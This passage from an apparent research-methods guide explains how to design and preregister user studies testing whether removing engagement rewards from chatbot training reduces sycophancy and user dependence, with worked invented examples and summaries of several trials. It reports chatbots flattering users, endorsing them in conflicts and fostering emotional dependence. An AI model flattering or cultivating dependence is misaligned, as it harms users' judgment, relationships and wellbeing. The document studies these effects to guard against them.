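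Task results also leave out some kinds of help, such as comforting someone after a bad day, which has no correct answer. Feeling understood may be valuable in itself, so experimenters should also collect ratings, but treat them as an outcome of the study, not as a measure of how much help people got.

The experimenter can safely compare average task results across the whole arms because random assignment made those groups alike. The difference shows how much the restriction reduced helpfulness, and the experimenter can use it to build a control with the same reduction. Comparing only users who completed the same number of tasks would reintroduce bias from unmeasured traits, even with perfect task results, because skilled users complete more tasks and may also be less prone to dependence.

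### A placebo restriction

In a drug trial, patients in both groups know that they might be getting the drug. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that if patients' expectations depend only on what they know, those expectations are the same in both groups, so comparing the drug with a placebo can isolate the effect of the active ingredient. A placebo restriction applies this idea to training by reducing helpfulness about as much as the real restriction does while leaving the targeted incentive in place.

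An experimenter can make a placebo by withholding something useful, such as web search, from the finished unrestricted model in a share of conversations. This doesn't change the model's training, so the model should keep the habits that training rewarded. In a pilot study, the experimenter adjusts the share until users' task results match those of the restricted arm.

Stopping training early would also make the unrestricted model less helpful, but it would have less time to learn to flatter. Adding noise to the helpfulness scores during training would weaken their influence relative to the engagement reward, so the model might flatter more than the ordinary unrestricted one.

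Here is an invented result for three arms, with dependence on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Arm | Targeted incentive | Helpfulness | Average dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Present | Higher | 40 |
| Placebo restriction | Present | Lower | 38 |
| Restricted | Removed | Lower | 34 |

The total effect is 34 − 40 = −6. Making the model less helpful while keeping the incentive reproduces 38 − 40 = −2 of it. The remaining 34 − 38 = −4 is the controlled direct effect at the lower level of helpfulness, because those two arms are equally helpful and only one has the incentive.

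This calculation assumes that the placebo reduces helpfulness as much as the restriction does. Suppose task completion is 5 percentage points lower in the restricted arm than in the unrestricted arm, but 8 points lower in the placebo arm. If dependence falls in proportion to lost helpfulness, the restriction's loss of helpfulness accounts for only 5/8 of the 2 points, or 1.25, which leaves 4.75.

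The restricted model and the placebo should also lose helpfulness on the same kinds of tasks. If the restricted model has become worse at personal advice and the placebo is worse at current news, different users may leave each one even when the models' average task results match. The experimenter should therefore compare results separately for each type of task and user.

The placebo must also not affect people in any other way. If the model keeps apologising that search is unavailable, users may become irritated, and this could reduce their attachment more than the missing information does.

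A three-arm study also has to be larger. Compared with detecting a 6-point difference, detecting a 4-point difference with the same statistical power takes 2.25 times as many people per arm, and detecting a 2-point difference takes nine times as many.

### Crossing training with helpfulness

Lost helpfulness explains a third of the restriction's effect, 2 points out of 6, only if losing helpfulness has the same effect on users of both models. To check this, the experimenter needs a fourth arm in which users get the restricted model with enough extra help, such as a better search tool, to bring their task results up to the unrestricted arm's. The table shows two possible results for this arm.

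| Training | Higher helpfulness | Lower helpfulness | Effect of losing helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| Restricted, if the fourth arm scores 36 | 36 | 34 | −2 |
| Restricted, if the fourth arm scores 39 | 39 | 34 | −5 |

If the score is 36, the restriction lowers dependence by 4 points at either level of helpfulness, and losing helpfulness lowers it by 2 points under either kind of training. The experimenter therefore gets the same split whichever way they calculate it.

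With a score of 39, the restriction lowers dependence by 4 points when the model is less helpful but by only 1 point when it is more helpful. The total of 6 can therefore be split into 2 points for helpfulness and 4 for the restriction, or 5 for helpfulness and 1 for the restriction, and neither split is more correct. Such an interaction is quite plausible, because people may keep returning to a very useful model whether or not it flatters them, whereas flattery may be the main attraction of a less useful one. A developer who planned to restore the lost helpfulness should then expect the restriction to lower dependence by 1 point, not 4.

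Acharya, Blackwell and Sen recommend a design of this kind in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (2018). Researchers randomise the treatment for everyone and set the mediator for only some participants. In one example, about fictional nominees to the US Supreme Court, the nominee's race made less difference when researchers also told respondents the nominee's party. This suggests that respondents who weren't told the party guessed it from the race.

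Acharya and colleagues call the total effect minus the controlled direct effect the "eliminated effect". It combines the effect that passes through the mediator with any interaction. If the fourth arm scores 39, the eliminated effect with helpfulness fixed at the lower level is −2, made up of −5 through helpfulness and +3 from the interaction. The two parts can be calculated separately in this example because everyone in an arm gets the same amount of help. Real users get different amounts, so four averages are not enough to separate the parts.

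Averages can also hide an interaction completely. Imai and colleagues construct a population of two equal groups in which the mediator has opposite effects. The averages show no interaction, and the standard calculation puts the effect through the mediator at 0, although its true value is 1, the largest possible in their example. An experimenter can reduce this risk by comparing the four arms separately within groups of people who differed in some relevant way before the study, such as in loneliness.

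Letting each person try both models would provide more information per participant, but only if the first model had no lasting influence. Imai and colleagues' crossover design requires that there be no such carry-over. Someone who has become attached to one chatbot over a month won't start the next month as a new user, so the design doesn't suit a study of dependence.

### Fixing the amount of use

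An experimenter can control how long people spend with the models, the next step on the indirect route, instead of controlling helpfulness. Kirk and colleagues gave everyone the same schedule of short weekday chats, so even a large difference in helpfulness would have had little chance to change the time people spent.

A fixed schedule gives the controlled direct effect at that amount of use, which is whether ten minutes with one model does more harm than ten minutes with the other. But developers reward engagement because they want people to stay longer or return more often, so fixing use leaves out of the comparison some of the harm that the restriction should prevent.

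Suppose dependence averages 40 with the unrestricted model and 34 with the restricted one when people use them freely, but 37 and 35 when everyone has ten minutes a day. The restriction's effect shrinks from −6 to −2, so the amount of use matters. It is still unclear whether people used the restricted model less because it had stopped flattering them or because it was less helpful. A placebo arm with free use would help distinguish these explanations.

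The experimenter also has to decide whether to fix the time users spend with the model or the number of tasks they complete. Users of a less helpful model will complete fewer tasks if everyone gets ten minutes, and will spend longer with the model if everyone has to complete three tasks.

Participants may not keep to a schedule. Imai and colleagues describe a design in which researchers instead encourage a randomly chosen group to change the mediator, for instance with a small payment for each day they use the model. The results then apply only to people whose behaviour the payment changes, and these may not include the heaviest users.

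Comparing users of the two models who chose the same amount of use would repeat the mistake of matching by ratings. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect, but heavier voluntary use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. If lonely people chat more, users of the two models can differ in loneliness even when they chat the same amount.

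### People who leave

Some users will abandon a less helpful model, and many of them will switch to another chatbot. Suppose 80% of the restricted arm stay with their model and average 32 for dependence, while the 20% who switch to a rival average 42. The whole arm averages 34, which gives the total effect of −6. Leaving out the people who switched would suggest an effect of −8.

The experimenter should therefore analyse everyone in the arm they were first assigned to. The result is the effect of one company adopting the restriction when its competitors don't. If a law imposed the restriction on every company, people who left would find only restricted models elsewhere, and the effect might be larger.

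Measuring how many people switch requires data from outside the study's own chatbot. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* used a browser extension that recorded once a minute whether one of three social media sites was on the screen. A similar extension could record visits to other chatbots if participants agreed, though it would miss apps on their phones.

People who abandon the model may also stop answering the study's questions. Coppock (2019) describes a similar problem in an experiment that sent emails to US election officials. Officials answered 70.5% of emails signed with white, non-Latino names and 64.8% of those signed with Latino names. Friendliness can be measured only in replies, and the officials who answered emails signed with Latino names may have been friendlier than those who answered the other emails. Similarly, people who stay with a less helpful chatbot until the final survey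 may be unusually fond of it.

The experimenter can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values the effect could take depending on what the missing answers would have been. In this invented example, the outcome is whether a person counts as dependent on the chatbot after a month.

| | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who answered the final survey | 950 | 850 |
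| Dependent, among those who answered | 190 (20%) | 136 (16%) |
| Share of everyone, if no missing person is dependent | 19.0% | 13.6% |
| Share of everyone, if every missing person is dependent | 24.0% | 28.6% |

Among people who answered, the restriction seems to reduce dependence by 4 percentage points. Among all participants, including those who didn't answer, the effect could be anywhere from −10.4 points (13.6 − 24.0) to +9.6 points (28.6 − 19.0), before allowing for sampling error. This range is 20 points wide, the sum of the shares of people missing from the two groups (5% and 15%).

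The range can be narrowed by assuming that everyone who answered in the restricted arm would also have answered in the unrestricted arm. Then about 100 of the 950 people who answered in the unrestricted arm would not have answered if given the restricted model. If all 100 were dependent, the rate of dependence among the other 850 is 10.6%, and if none were, it is 22.4%. The restriction's effect on people who would answer in either arm is therefore between −6.4 and +5.4 percentage points. The assumption fails if some people give up on the unrestricted model because they dislike being flattered.

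Getting more answers works better than adding assumptions. The experimenter can pay people to complete the final survey whether or not they still use the chatbot, and tell them so at the start. If only 10 people in each arm were missing and the rates among the rest were still about 20% and 16%, the effect would be between about −5 and −3 points.

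## Choosing and preregistering the user outcomes

A survey that measures the wrong thing is of little use, even if everyone completes it. Researchers call an outcome measured on users an endpoint, and a study's main claim is based on its primary endpoint. The experimenter has to choose the primary endpoint before seeing any results. The first rule is that neither arm's training may have rewarded that endpoint or a closely related measure.

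### Keeping the reward out of the endpoint

If the endpoint counts the thumbs-up clicks that training rewarded, as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did, the design of the comparison guarantees that the unrestricted arm will win. A satisfaction survey is hardly better, because the behaviour that earned the clicks will usually raise satisfaction too.

The restricted arm can also get an unfair advantage. Suppose its reward comes from a language model that penalises flattery, and the experimenter then uses the same language model to count flattering replies in users' conversations. Training has already fitted the restricted model to that judge, including its mistakes, so the experimenter needs a different judge for the count.

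If training rewarded return visits in only one arm, more return visits in that arm confirm that training worked, whether the experimenter counts them as a benefit or as a sign of dependence. The experimenter still has to find out what else changed for the users.

### What each endpoint can miss

| Endpoint | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Harm that appears later, and the effect of flattery on the rating |
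| Later rating or regret | Better options that the user never heard about |
| Consequences of advice | Help with no checkable result, such as comfort |
| Accuracy of beliefs | Harm to people who have their facts right |
| Dependence on the chatbot | Reliance that the user doesn't notice or admit |
| Loneliness | Lost contact that the user doesn't miss |
| Time with other people | Whether the contact was any good |
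| Amount of use | Whether the time did the user any good |

Immediate and later ratings can disagree sharply, as they did in Liang and colleagues' shop experiment. The consequences of advice are harder to measure outside such an experiment, and asking whether people took the advice isn't enough. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same study found no improvement in their wellbeing.

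The amount of use is the most ambiguous endpoint in the table. Someone who spends an hour a day with a chatbot may be learning Spanish or avoiding their family, and someone who leaves early may have found a good answer or given up on getting one. Use is still worth recording because it helps explain other results, but it can't show by itself that either arm's users are better off.

### Four scales over 28 days

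The trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI shows how researchers have chosen endpoints for a longer study. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The two voices differed in their standing instructions but not in their training, so the trial tested the effects of behaviour and did not test a restriction on optimisation.

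The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts a person's life. Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less, so a study that measured only loneliness would have reported an improvement and missed the decline in socialising. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause either change, because every participant used it and the season may have mattered.

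The table gives differences in points at the end of the trial. A dash means that the researchers reported no significant difference.

| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | – | – | – |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
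| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

These differences are small. Emotional dependence had a standard deviation of 0.73 after the first week, so even the largest effect, 0.11 points, is only about 0.15 standard deviations. Because the average was then 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, even removing all measured dependence would have lowered it by only 0.45 points. An experimenter who expects most people to score near the bottom should choose a more sensitive scale or recruit people with higher scores.

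The figures are also hard to interpret as treatment effects because Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, which the conditions themselves affected. Average daily use was 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 minutes with the engaging voice. If each extra minute raised dependence by 0.05 points, the 1.81-minute difference would cancel about 0.09 of the 0.11-point benefit. The adjustment may explain why the 2026 summary of this trial in the previous section mentions no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

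The starting values for dependence and problematic use were measured at the end of the first week, so adjusting for them removes part of any effect that had appeared by then. An experimenter can avoid this by asking about chatbots in general before assigning anyone to a model.

The final analysis included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded people who missed three daily tasks in a row, returned surveys late or averaged fewer than ten messages per session. A participant's condition can affect each of these behaviours, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

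### Why the link with heavy use is not a treatment effect

In the trial's best-known result, each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with 0.10 points more dependence, 0.04 more problematic use, 0.03 more loneliness and 0.05 less socialising. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use. They set a minimum of five minutes, and participants chose whether to continue. Participants' daily averages ranged from about 1 minute to nearly 28.

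The companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and that heavier use went with a decline in socialising (−0.217). Adjusting for people's starting scores deals with the difference measured on the first day, but the results could still mislead if, for example, a breakup in the second week makes someone both withdraw from friends and talk to ChatGPT.

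Causation may also run the other way, since people who become dependent on a chatbot will probably use it more. To estimate the effect of heavy use, the experimenter would have to randomise something that changes how much people use the chatbot, such as a daily limit. A study of a restriction on optimisation doesn't need this estimate, because it can compare dependence between the arms, including every participant however much they used the chatbot.

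### A conflict with someone else

Cheng and colleagues chose outcomes closer to the harm they suspected. In the version of their study that *Science* published in March 2026, they report three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. One of these also varied how human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn live chat.

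The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the sycophantic replies, on seven-point scales.

| Endpoint | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
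| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The sycophantic model looks worse on the first two rows, but would have looked better if judged only on the last two. This is strong experimental evidence that ratings can move in the opposite direction to an outcome that matters to someone else. Neither a friendlier style nor a human label significantly changed the effect on the first two endpoints.

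The live chat was more realistic than the imagined conflicts, but its evidence of harm is less certain. In the imagined conflicts, feeling more in the right was probably a mistake, because outside readers had judged otherwise. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked about ambiguous ones, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral model, so they can't show how much of the gap came from endorsement and how much from criticism.

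Willingness to repair a relationship is an intention, and the closest measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person. In it, 75% apologised or admitted fault after non-sycophantic replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. The researchers labelled this analysis exploratory, so it is a good candidate for the primary endpoint of another study. An even better endpoint would be whether participants had contacted the other person within two weeks and, if possible, what that person thought of the contact.

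The effect on willingness to repair was 2.7 times as large in the first experiment as in the live chat. If answers vary equally in both settings, an experimenter who used the larger effect to set the sample size for a live study would recruit about a seventh of the participants needed.

### When to measure

Anderson and colleagues argue that developers should offer a mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing, and propose measuring it with opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. The follow-ups would cover outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards the user's goals. They also suggest using established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale, alongside questions about the particular decision.

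One of their examples shows why a single conversation may be too short. A user keeps asking whether someone who rarely replies might still be interested in them. Each time, the model says the person is probably busy, which is kind and may be true. A rater might not object to any single reply, but over several weeks the reassurance may keep the user from facing the likely answer.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-ups can be biased, sparse and bad for privacy. An opt-in survey creates a further problem if more people opt in from one arm of the experiment, so the experimenter should ask for consent before assigning people to models. Anderson and colleagues also propose using follow-ups as training signals once researchers have validated them. A developer who does that needs a new primary endpoint, because the follow-up has become part of the reward.

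The right delay before measuring an outcome depends on how quickly the harm would develop. Regret about a purchase can appear within days of delivery, while withdrawal from friends may take months. A longer delay gives the effect time to grow, but more participants drop out. A general measure such as life satisfaction may barely change, because a chatbot is a small part of most people's lives.

Whatever the delay, the experimenter should name one date for the main test in advance. Kirk and colleagues' participants tired of the friendlier models but became sadder to lose them, so an experimenter who waited for the results before choosing between the first and fourth weeks could have reached a different conclusion. A second survey some weeks after access ends can show whether dependence lasts, but it should be a secondary endpoint.

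### One test for harm and one for helpfulness

A restriction has not succeeded if it makes people less dependent by giving them a useless model. The study therefore needs two primary tests, one to show that the restricted arm does less harm and one to show that it isn't less helpful by more than a set margin. The second is a non-inferiority test like the one for capability, except that it uses the participants' own results.

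*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for commercial tests. A company tests whether its success metrics have improved and whether its "guardrail" metrics have worsened by no more than a set margin. It also checks every metric for significant deterioration.

Both tests need a threshold, which for harm is the smallest effect that would matter. Researchers can estimate it by asking people in a pilot study whether they have become more reliant on their chatbot, then comparing the answers with changes in their scores. If scores rise by 5 points on a 100-point scale among people who say "slightly more" and by 1 point among those who say "no change", a change of about 4 points is noticeable to one person. A smaller average change can still matter, since an average of 2 points could mean that half the users changed by 4 points and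 the rest did not change. Convention alone is a poor guide, because a "small" standardised effect may be trivial for one outcome and serious for another.

To set the margin for helpfulness, the experimenter can ask pilot participants how much help they would give up for lower dependence. If they would accept completing 3 fewer tasks in 100, but not 5 fewer, for a 2-point fall in dependence, the margin should be 3 percentage points.

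These numbers determine the size of the study. The number of people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% level is about

n = 21σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. With σ = 20 and δ = 2, n is 2,100. Suppose the helpfulness score also has a standard deviation of 20, and the restriction truly lowers it by 1 point. Only 2 points of the 3-point margin are left, so that test needs 2,100 people per arm as well. The chance of passing both is roughly 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, if the two results are independent.

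Adjusting for dependence measured before the study can make the first test more precise. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment removes 0.7², or 49%, of the variance, which cuts the required sample by about half. The helpfulness test would then determine the sample size.

With 2,100 people per arm, each 95% confidence interval extends about 1.2 points either side of the estimate. The possible results include:

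| Dependence: restricted minus unrestricted | Helpfulness: restricted minus unrestricted | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −2.6 (−3.8 to −1.4) | −1.2 (−2.4 to 0.0) | Less dependence, with helpfulness inside the margin |
| −2.6 (−3.8 to −1.4) | −2.5 (−3.7 to −1.3) | Less dependence, but possibly too much lost help |
| −0.4 (−1.6 to +0.8) | −0.3 (−1.5 to +0.9) | No worthwhile effect on dependence |

The whole interval in the last row lies within 2 points of zero, which is evidence that any effect is too small to matter, not just a failure to detect one. A result of −1.5 (−2.7 to −0.3) would be less clear, because it would show that the restriction reduced dependence but not that the reduction was large enough to matter.

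### The cost of many endpoints

An experimenter who measures twenty outcomes and tests each at the 5% level will probably find something even if the restriction does nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The MIT and OpenAI trial shows how quickly tests accumulate. Its preregistered questions were whether people with the engaging voice would differ from those with text or the neutral voice, and whether personal conversations would differ from non-personal or open-ended ones. That makes four comparisons on each of four outcomes, or 16 tests, with no primary outcome and no predicted direction. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at a 5% threshold would be 56%. Related outcomes such as dependence and problematic use tend to be correlated, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

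The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each result needs a p-value below 0.0025. The study would then need about 1.9 times as many people to have an 80% chance of detecting a given effect.

Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. The experimenter sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

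The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows more false positives in return for more discoveries. It is designed to keep the expected share of reported findings that are false below a chosen level, such as 5%. With five tests at the 5% level, the experimenter compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the second smallest with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. The largest p-value that passes counts as a finding, along with every smaller one. Cheng and colleagues applied this method across the outcomes within each experiment.

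Here is how the methods treat five invented results.

| Endpoint | p-value | No correction | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False beliefs | 0.011 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loneliness | 0.020 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Time with friends | 0.045 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sleep | 0.300 | No | No | No | No |

Holm's method suits secondary endpoints that might support a public claim, since even one false claim could mislead people. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for deciding which outcomes to study again.

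The two primary tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the experimenter will claim success only if both pass. If the restriction has no effect on dependence, for example, the experimenter can claim success only if the dependence test gives a false positive. A correction would be needed if the experimenter planned to claim success when either loneliness or dependence improved, because either test could then produce a false positive that led to the claim.

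### Harm to one user in fifty

A well-chosen primary endpoint can still miss harm to a small share of users, such as the susceptible 2% in Williams and colleagues' simulations. The table shows how many participants a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting this harm if each affected person lost 10 wellbeing points, again assuming a standard deviation of 20.

| People compared | Average loss | People needed per arm | People to screen per arm |
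|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.2 points | 157,000 | – |
| The 10% with the highest risk scores, including all susceptible people | 2 points | 1,570 | 15,700 |
| Only the susceptible 2% | 10 points | 63 | 3,150 |

Finding exactly the right 2% is unrealistic, but even a rough screening question would make the study a hundred times smaller.

When nobody knows which users to screen for, the experimenter can count the people who cross a threshold for serious harm. If 1% of users cross it in the restricted arm and 3% in the unrestricted arm, about 770 people per arm are enough. If the harm pushes only half of the susceptible people over the threshold, the unrestricted figure falls to 2% and the study needs about 2,300 people per arm.

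People dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation might belong in a high-risk group. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions of ChatGPT and found that these people often sought affirming replies for emotional support. Some posters also described isolated people as especially likely to become dependent on such replies. Reddit posters aren't a representative sample and may be wrong about the causes, but their accounts are a good reason to test for benefit as well as harm in this group.

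The experimenter has to define the group by something measured before assignment, such as a loneliness score of at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. Phang and colleagues recommend studying very heavy users, because emotional conversations in their data came disproportionately from a small minority of users. The experimenter can identify heavy users by their chatbot use in the month before enrolment, since use during the experiment is partly a result of the model.

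Even careful studies can blur the distinction. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues found larger effects among people who considered the adviser objective. But participants formed that opinion after reading the reply, so it can't define a group the way their earlier attitudes could.

Finding a significant effect in one group and not in another doesn't show that the effect differs between the groups. Suppose the restriction lowers dependence by 3 points among lonely people, with a standard error of 1.4, and by 1 point among the rest, with a standard error of 0.8. The first effect is significant (p = 0.03) and the second isn't (p = 0.21). The difference between the two effects is 2 points, with a standard error of √(1.4² + 0.8²), or 1.6, so it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The experimenter should preregister a test of that difference and recruit enough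 people in the smaller group for the test to be informative.

### A model preregistration entry

The entry below is for an invented test of removing an engagement reward. Its sample size allows for 10% of people not answering the final survey.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Removing the reward for return visits lowers dependence without an unacceptable loss of helpfulness. |
| Arms | Unrestricted: return visits have a weight of 0.3 in the reward. Restricted: the weight is 0. Both start from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, number of steps and other reward weights. |
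| Checkpoint rule | Release the final checkpoint of each run. If a run fails the written stability check, repeat it with the next listed seed and report the failure. |
| Primary harm endpoint | Dependence on chatbots in general, from 0 to 100. |
| Primary helpfulness endpoint | Percentage of ten set tasks that the person completes with the assigned model. Graders don't know the arm. |
| Time | Day 56 after assignment, whether or not the person still uses the model. |
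| Effect and margin | Smallest effect that matters: 2 points less dependence. Helpfulness margin: 3 percentage points. |
| Sample | 2,350 people per arm. |
| Analysis | Compare everyone in the arm they were assigned to, adjusting for dependence before assignment. Claim success only if the 95% interval for dependence is below 0 and the one for helpfulness is above −3. |
| Missing answers | Report the number in each arm and the bounds on both effects. |
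| Secondary endpoints | Loneliness, hours with friends, regret about advice and false beliefs, with Holm's correction. |
| Subgroup | People who score at least 3 out of 4 for loneliness before assignment. Test whether the effect on dependence differs from the effect in everyone else. |
| Exclusions | Duplicate accounts and failed attention checks, both identified before assignment. Nobody leaves the analysis because of how they used the model. |
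| Stopping | Stop recruiting at 4,700 people. Nobody compares the primary endpoints before the last survey, except independent safety monitors with a written rule for ending the study. |

The stopping rule matters because repeated checks create more chances for a false positive. If the experimenters test the results at five evenly spaced times and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, the overall chance of a false positive is about 14%. They can check early if they use stricter thresholds, but they have to set those in advance too.

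The sample size accounts for differences between users but not between training runs, so it gives stronger support to claims about the two released models than to claims about the effect of the reward.

### What to fix before training and before recruitment

An experimenter could register the whole plan on one day, but it is usually better to do so in two stages.

Before training, the experimenter has to fix the reward in each arm, the horizon, the rule for KL divergence, the number of runs and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. The experimenter should also fix the primary endpoints then. Otherwise the training team can't check that no reward, judge or selection rule uses them, and the experimenter could choose an outcome because it shows a difference already seen between the models.

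Some numbers can't be set until after a pilot study. Phang and colleagues tried out their procedure on about 100 people before registering their questions, mainly to fix technical problems and improve the questionnaires. A pilot can also supply the standard deviations, the response rate and the basis for the margin. The experimenter should then set the sample size, exact survey wording, smallest effect, margin, subgroup cut-off, exclusions and stopping rule before recruiting for the main study. Pilot participants shouldn't take part in the main study.

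Between the two stages, the experimenter will run tests without users and may find that the restriction hardly changed the model. Cancelling the user study could then be sensible, but it would keep a likely null result out of the published record. In the first registration, the experimenter should therefore specify how large a difference in behaviour is needed to go ahead with the user study, and commit to publishing the test results if the difference is smaller.

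## Exposing users to the arms

If the two models behave differently enough to justify a user study, the experimenter has to decide whether each person will talk to one model (a between-person design) or both (a within-person design).

### One model each, or all of them

A within-person design is more precise because people differ in how generously they rate things. Someone who gives everything 80 and someone who gives everything 40 add noise to a comparison between two groups, but not to a comparison of each person's own ratings. In the earlier sample-size example, detecting a 2-point difference took 2,100 people per arm, or 4,200 in total. If everyone rates both models and the two ratings have a correlation of ρ, the total is

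n = 21σ²(1 − ρ)/δ²

With ρ = 0.5, that comes to 1,050 people.

Having each person use both models in the same month works for ratings, because each rating applies to one model. But each person has only one dependence score for that month, and nobody can tell which model produced it. If people use the models one after the other, the first model's effect on dependence can carry over into the time they spend with the second. In this invented example, half of the first month's difference in dependence persists into the second.

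| Order | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, then restricted | 40 | 37 |
| Restricted, then unrestricted | 34 | 37 |

The true effect of the restriction is −6. Over both months, the unrestricted model averages 38.5 and the restricted one 35.5, so the estimated effect is only −3. The first month's data give the correct estimate, but using them alone makes the study a between-person design. A break between the months would help only if the experimenter knew how long attachment takes to fade.

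Companies face the same problem when they switch all their users back and forth between two algorithms. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a shopper who sees a product recommended by one algorithm and buys it after the company has switched to the other, so either algorithm might have led to the purchase.

Kirk and colleagues used both designs in their research on steered models. People compared four models side by side in the calibration study but used only one each in the month-long trial. After the month, people with relationship-seeking models believed more strongly that AI is conscious, by 4.93 points out of 100. In the separate single-session study, the difference a month later was 0.88 points, which could be due to chance. Comparing the models side by side for an afternoon would probably have missed this effect.

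### PRISM-X

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the steering research, also led a large within-person experiment. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back people who had rated chatbots' replies in 2023, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, took part. Each person talked to four models:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta released it;
- the same model tuned on the pooled 2023 ratings;
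- the same model tuned on those ratings with a small learned code for each person, so that it could adapt to individual tastes;
- a prompted model, either the 8B or the 70B version of Llama, with a description of the person in its instructions.

The tuning used pairs of replies to the same message. Compared with the starting model, it made the reply the person had preferred more probable and the other less probable.

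Participants held four rounds of conversation, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed one opening message, saw replies from all four models and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. The models appeared in random positions and were identified only by labels such as "Model A", which the researchers reassigned every round.

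| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with generic (0–100) | Weekly price people would pay, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Tuned for the individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The prices were hypothetical. The two tuned models differed by only 1.46 rating points, yet the experiment could detect the difference. A between-person study with one rating per person and a standard deviation of 20 would need about 3,900 people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting it.

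Tuning also changed how the models behaved. Another language model rated the conversations from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking and 0.46 higher for specificity, meaning concrete and tailored content. Their first replies were also 71 characters longer.

At a given length, ratings were 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much tuning changed each trait gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. Tuning therefore seems to have raised ratings more through specificity than through sycophancy, though the traits were not randomised separately.

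PRISM-X is valuable evidence about preference tuning, but it didn't test a restriction. Meta had already tuned the generic model on preferences, so the experiment compared more preference optimisation with less, and no arm received the same extra training under a limit. The ratings also measured something close to what the training had rewarded, and the researchers call it unsurprising that people preferred the preference-tuned models.

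A restricted arm could use the same 2023 ratings but leave out every pair in which the person preferred the more sycophantic reply. The unrestricted arm would leave out an equal number of randomly chosen pairs, so that both models trained on the same amount of data.

The four-panel screen also makes it hard to study engagement. Users split their time between the models, so even if one model gets more of that time, people might not spend longer with it if it were the only one they had. Flattery may also be easier to notice next to a plainer reply.

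### The same experiment with simulated users

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile and written preferences. In one version, the simulated user read the real person's four conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

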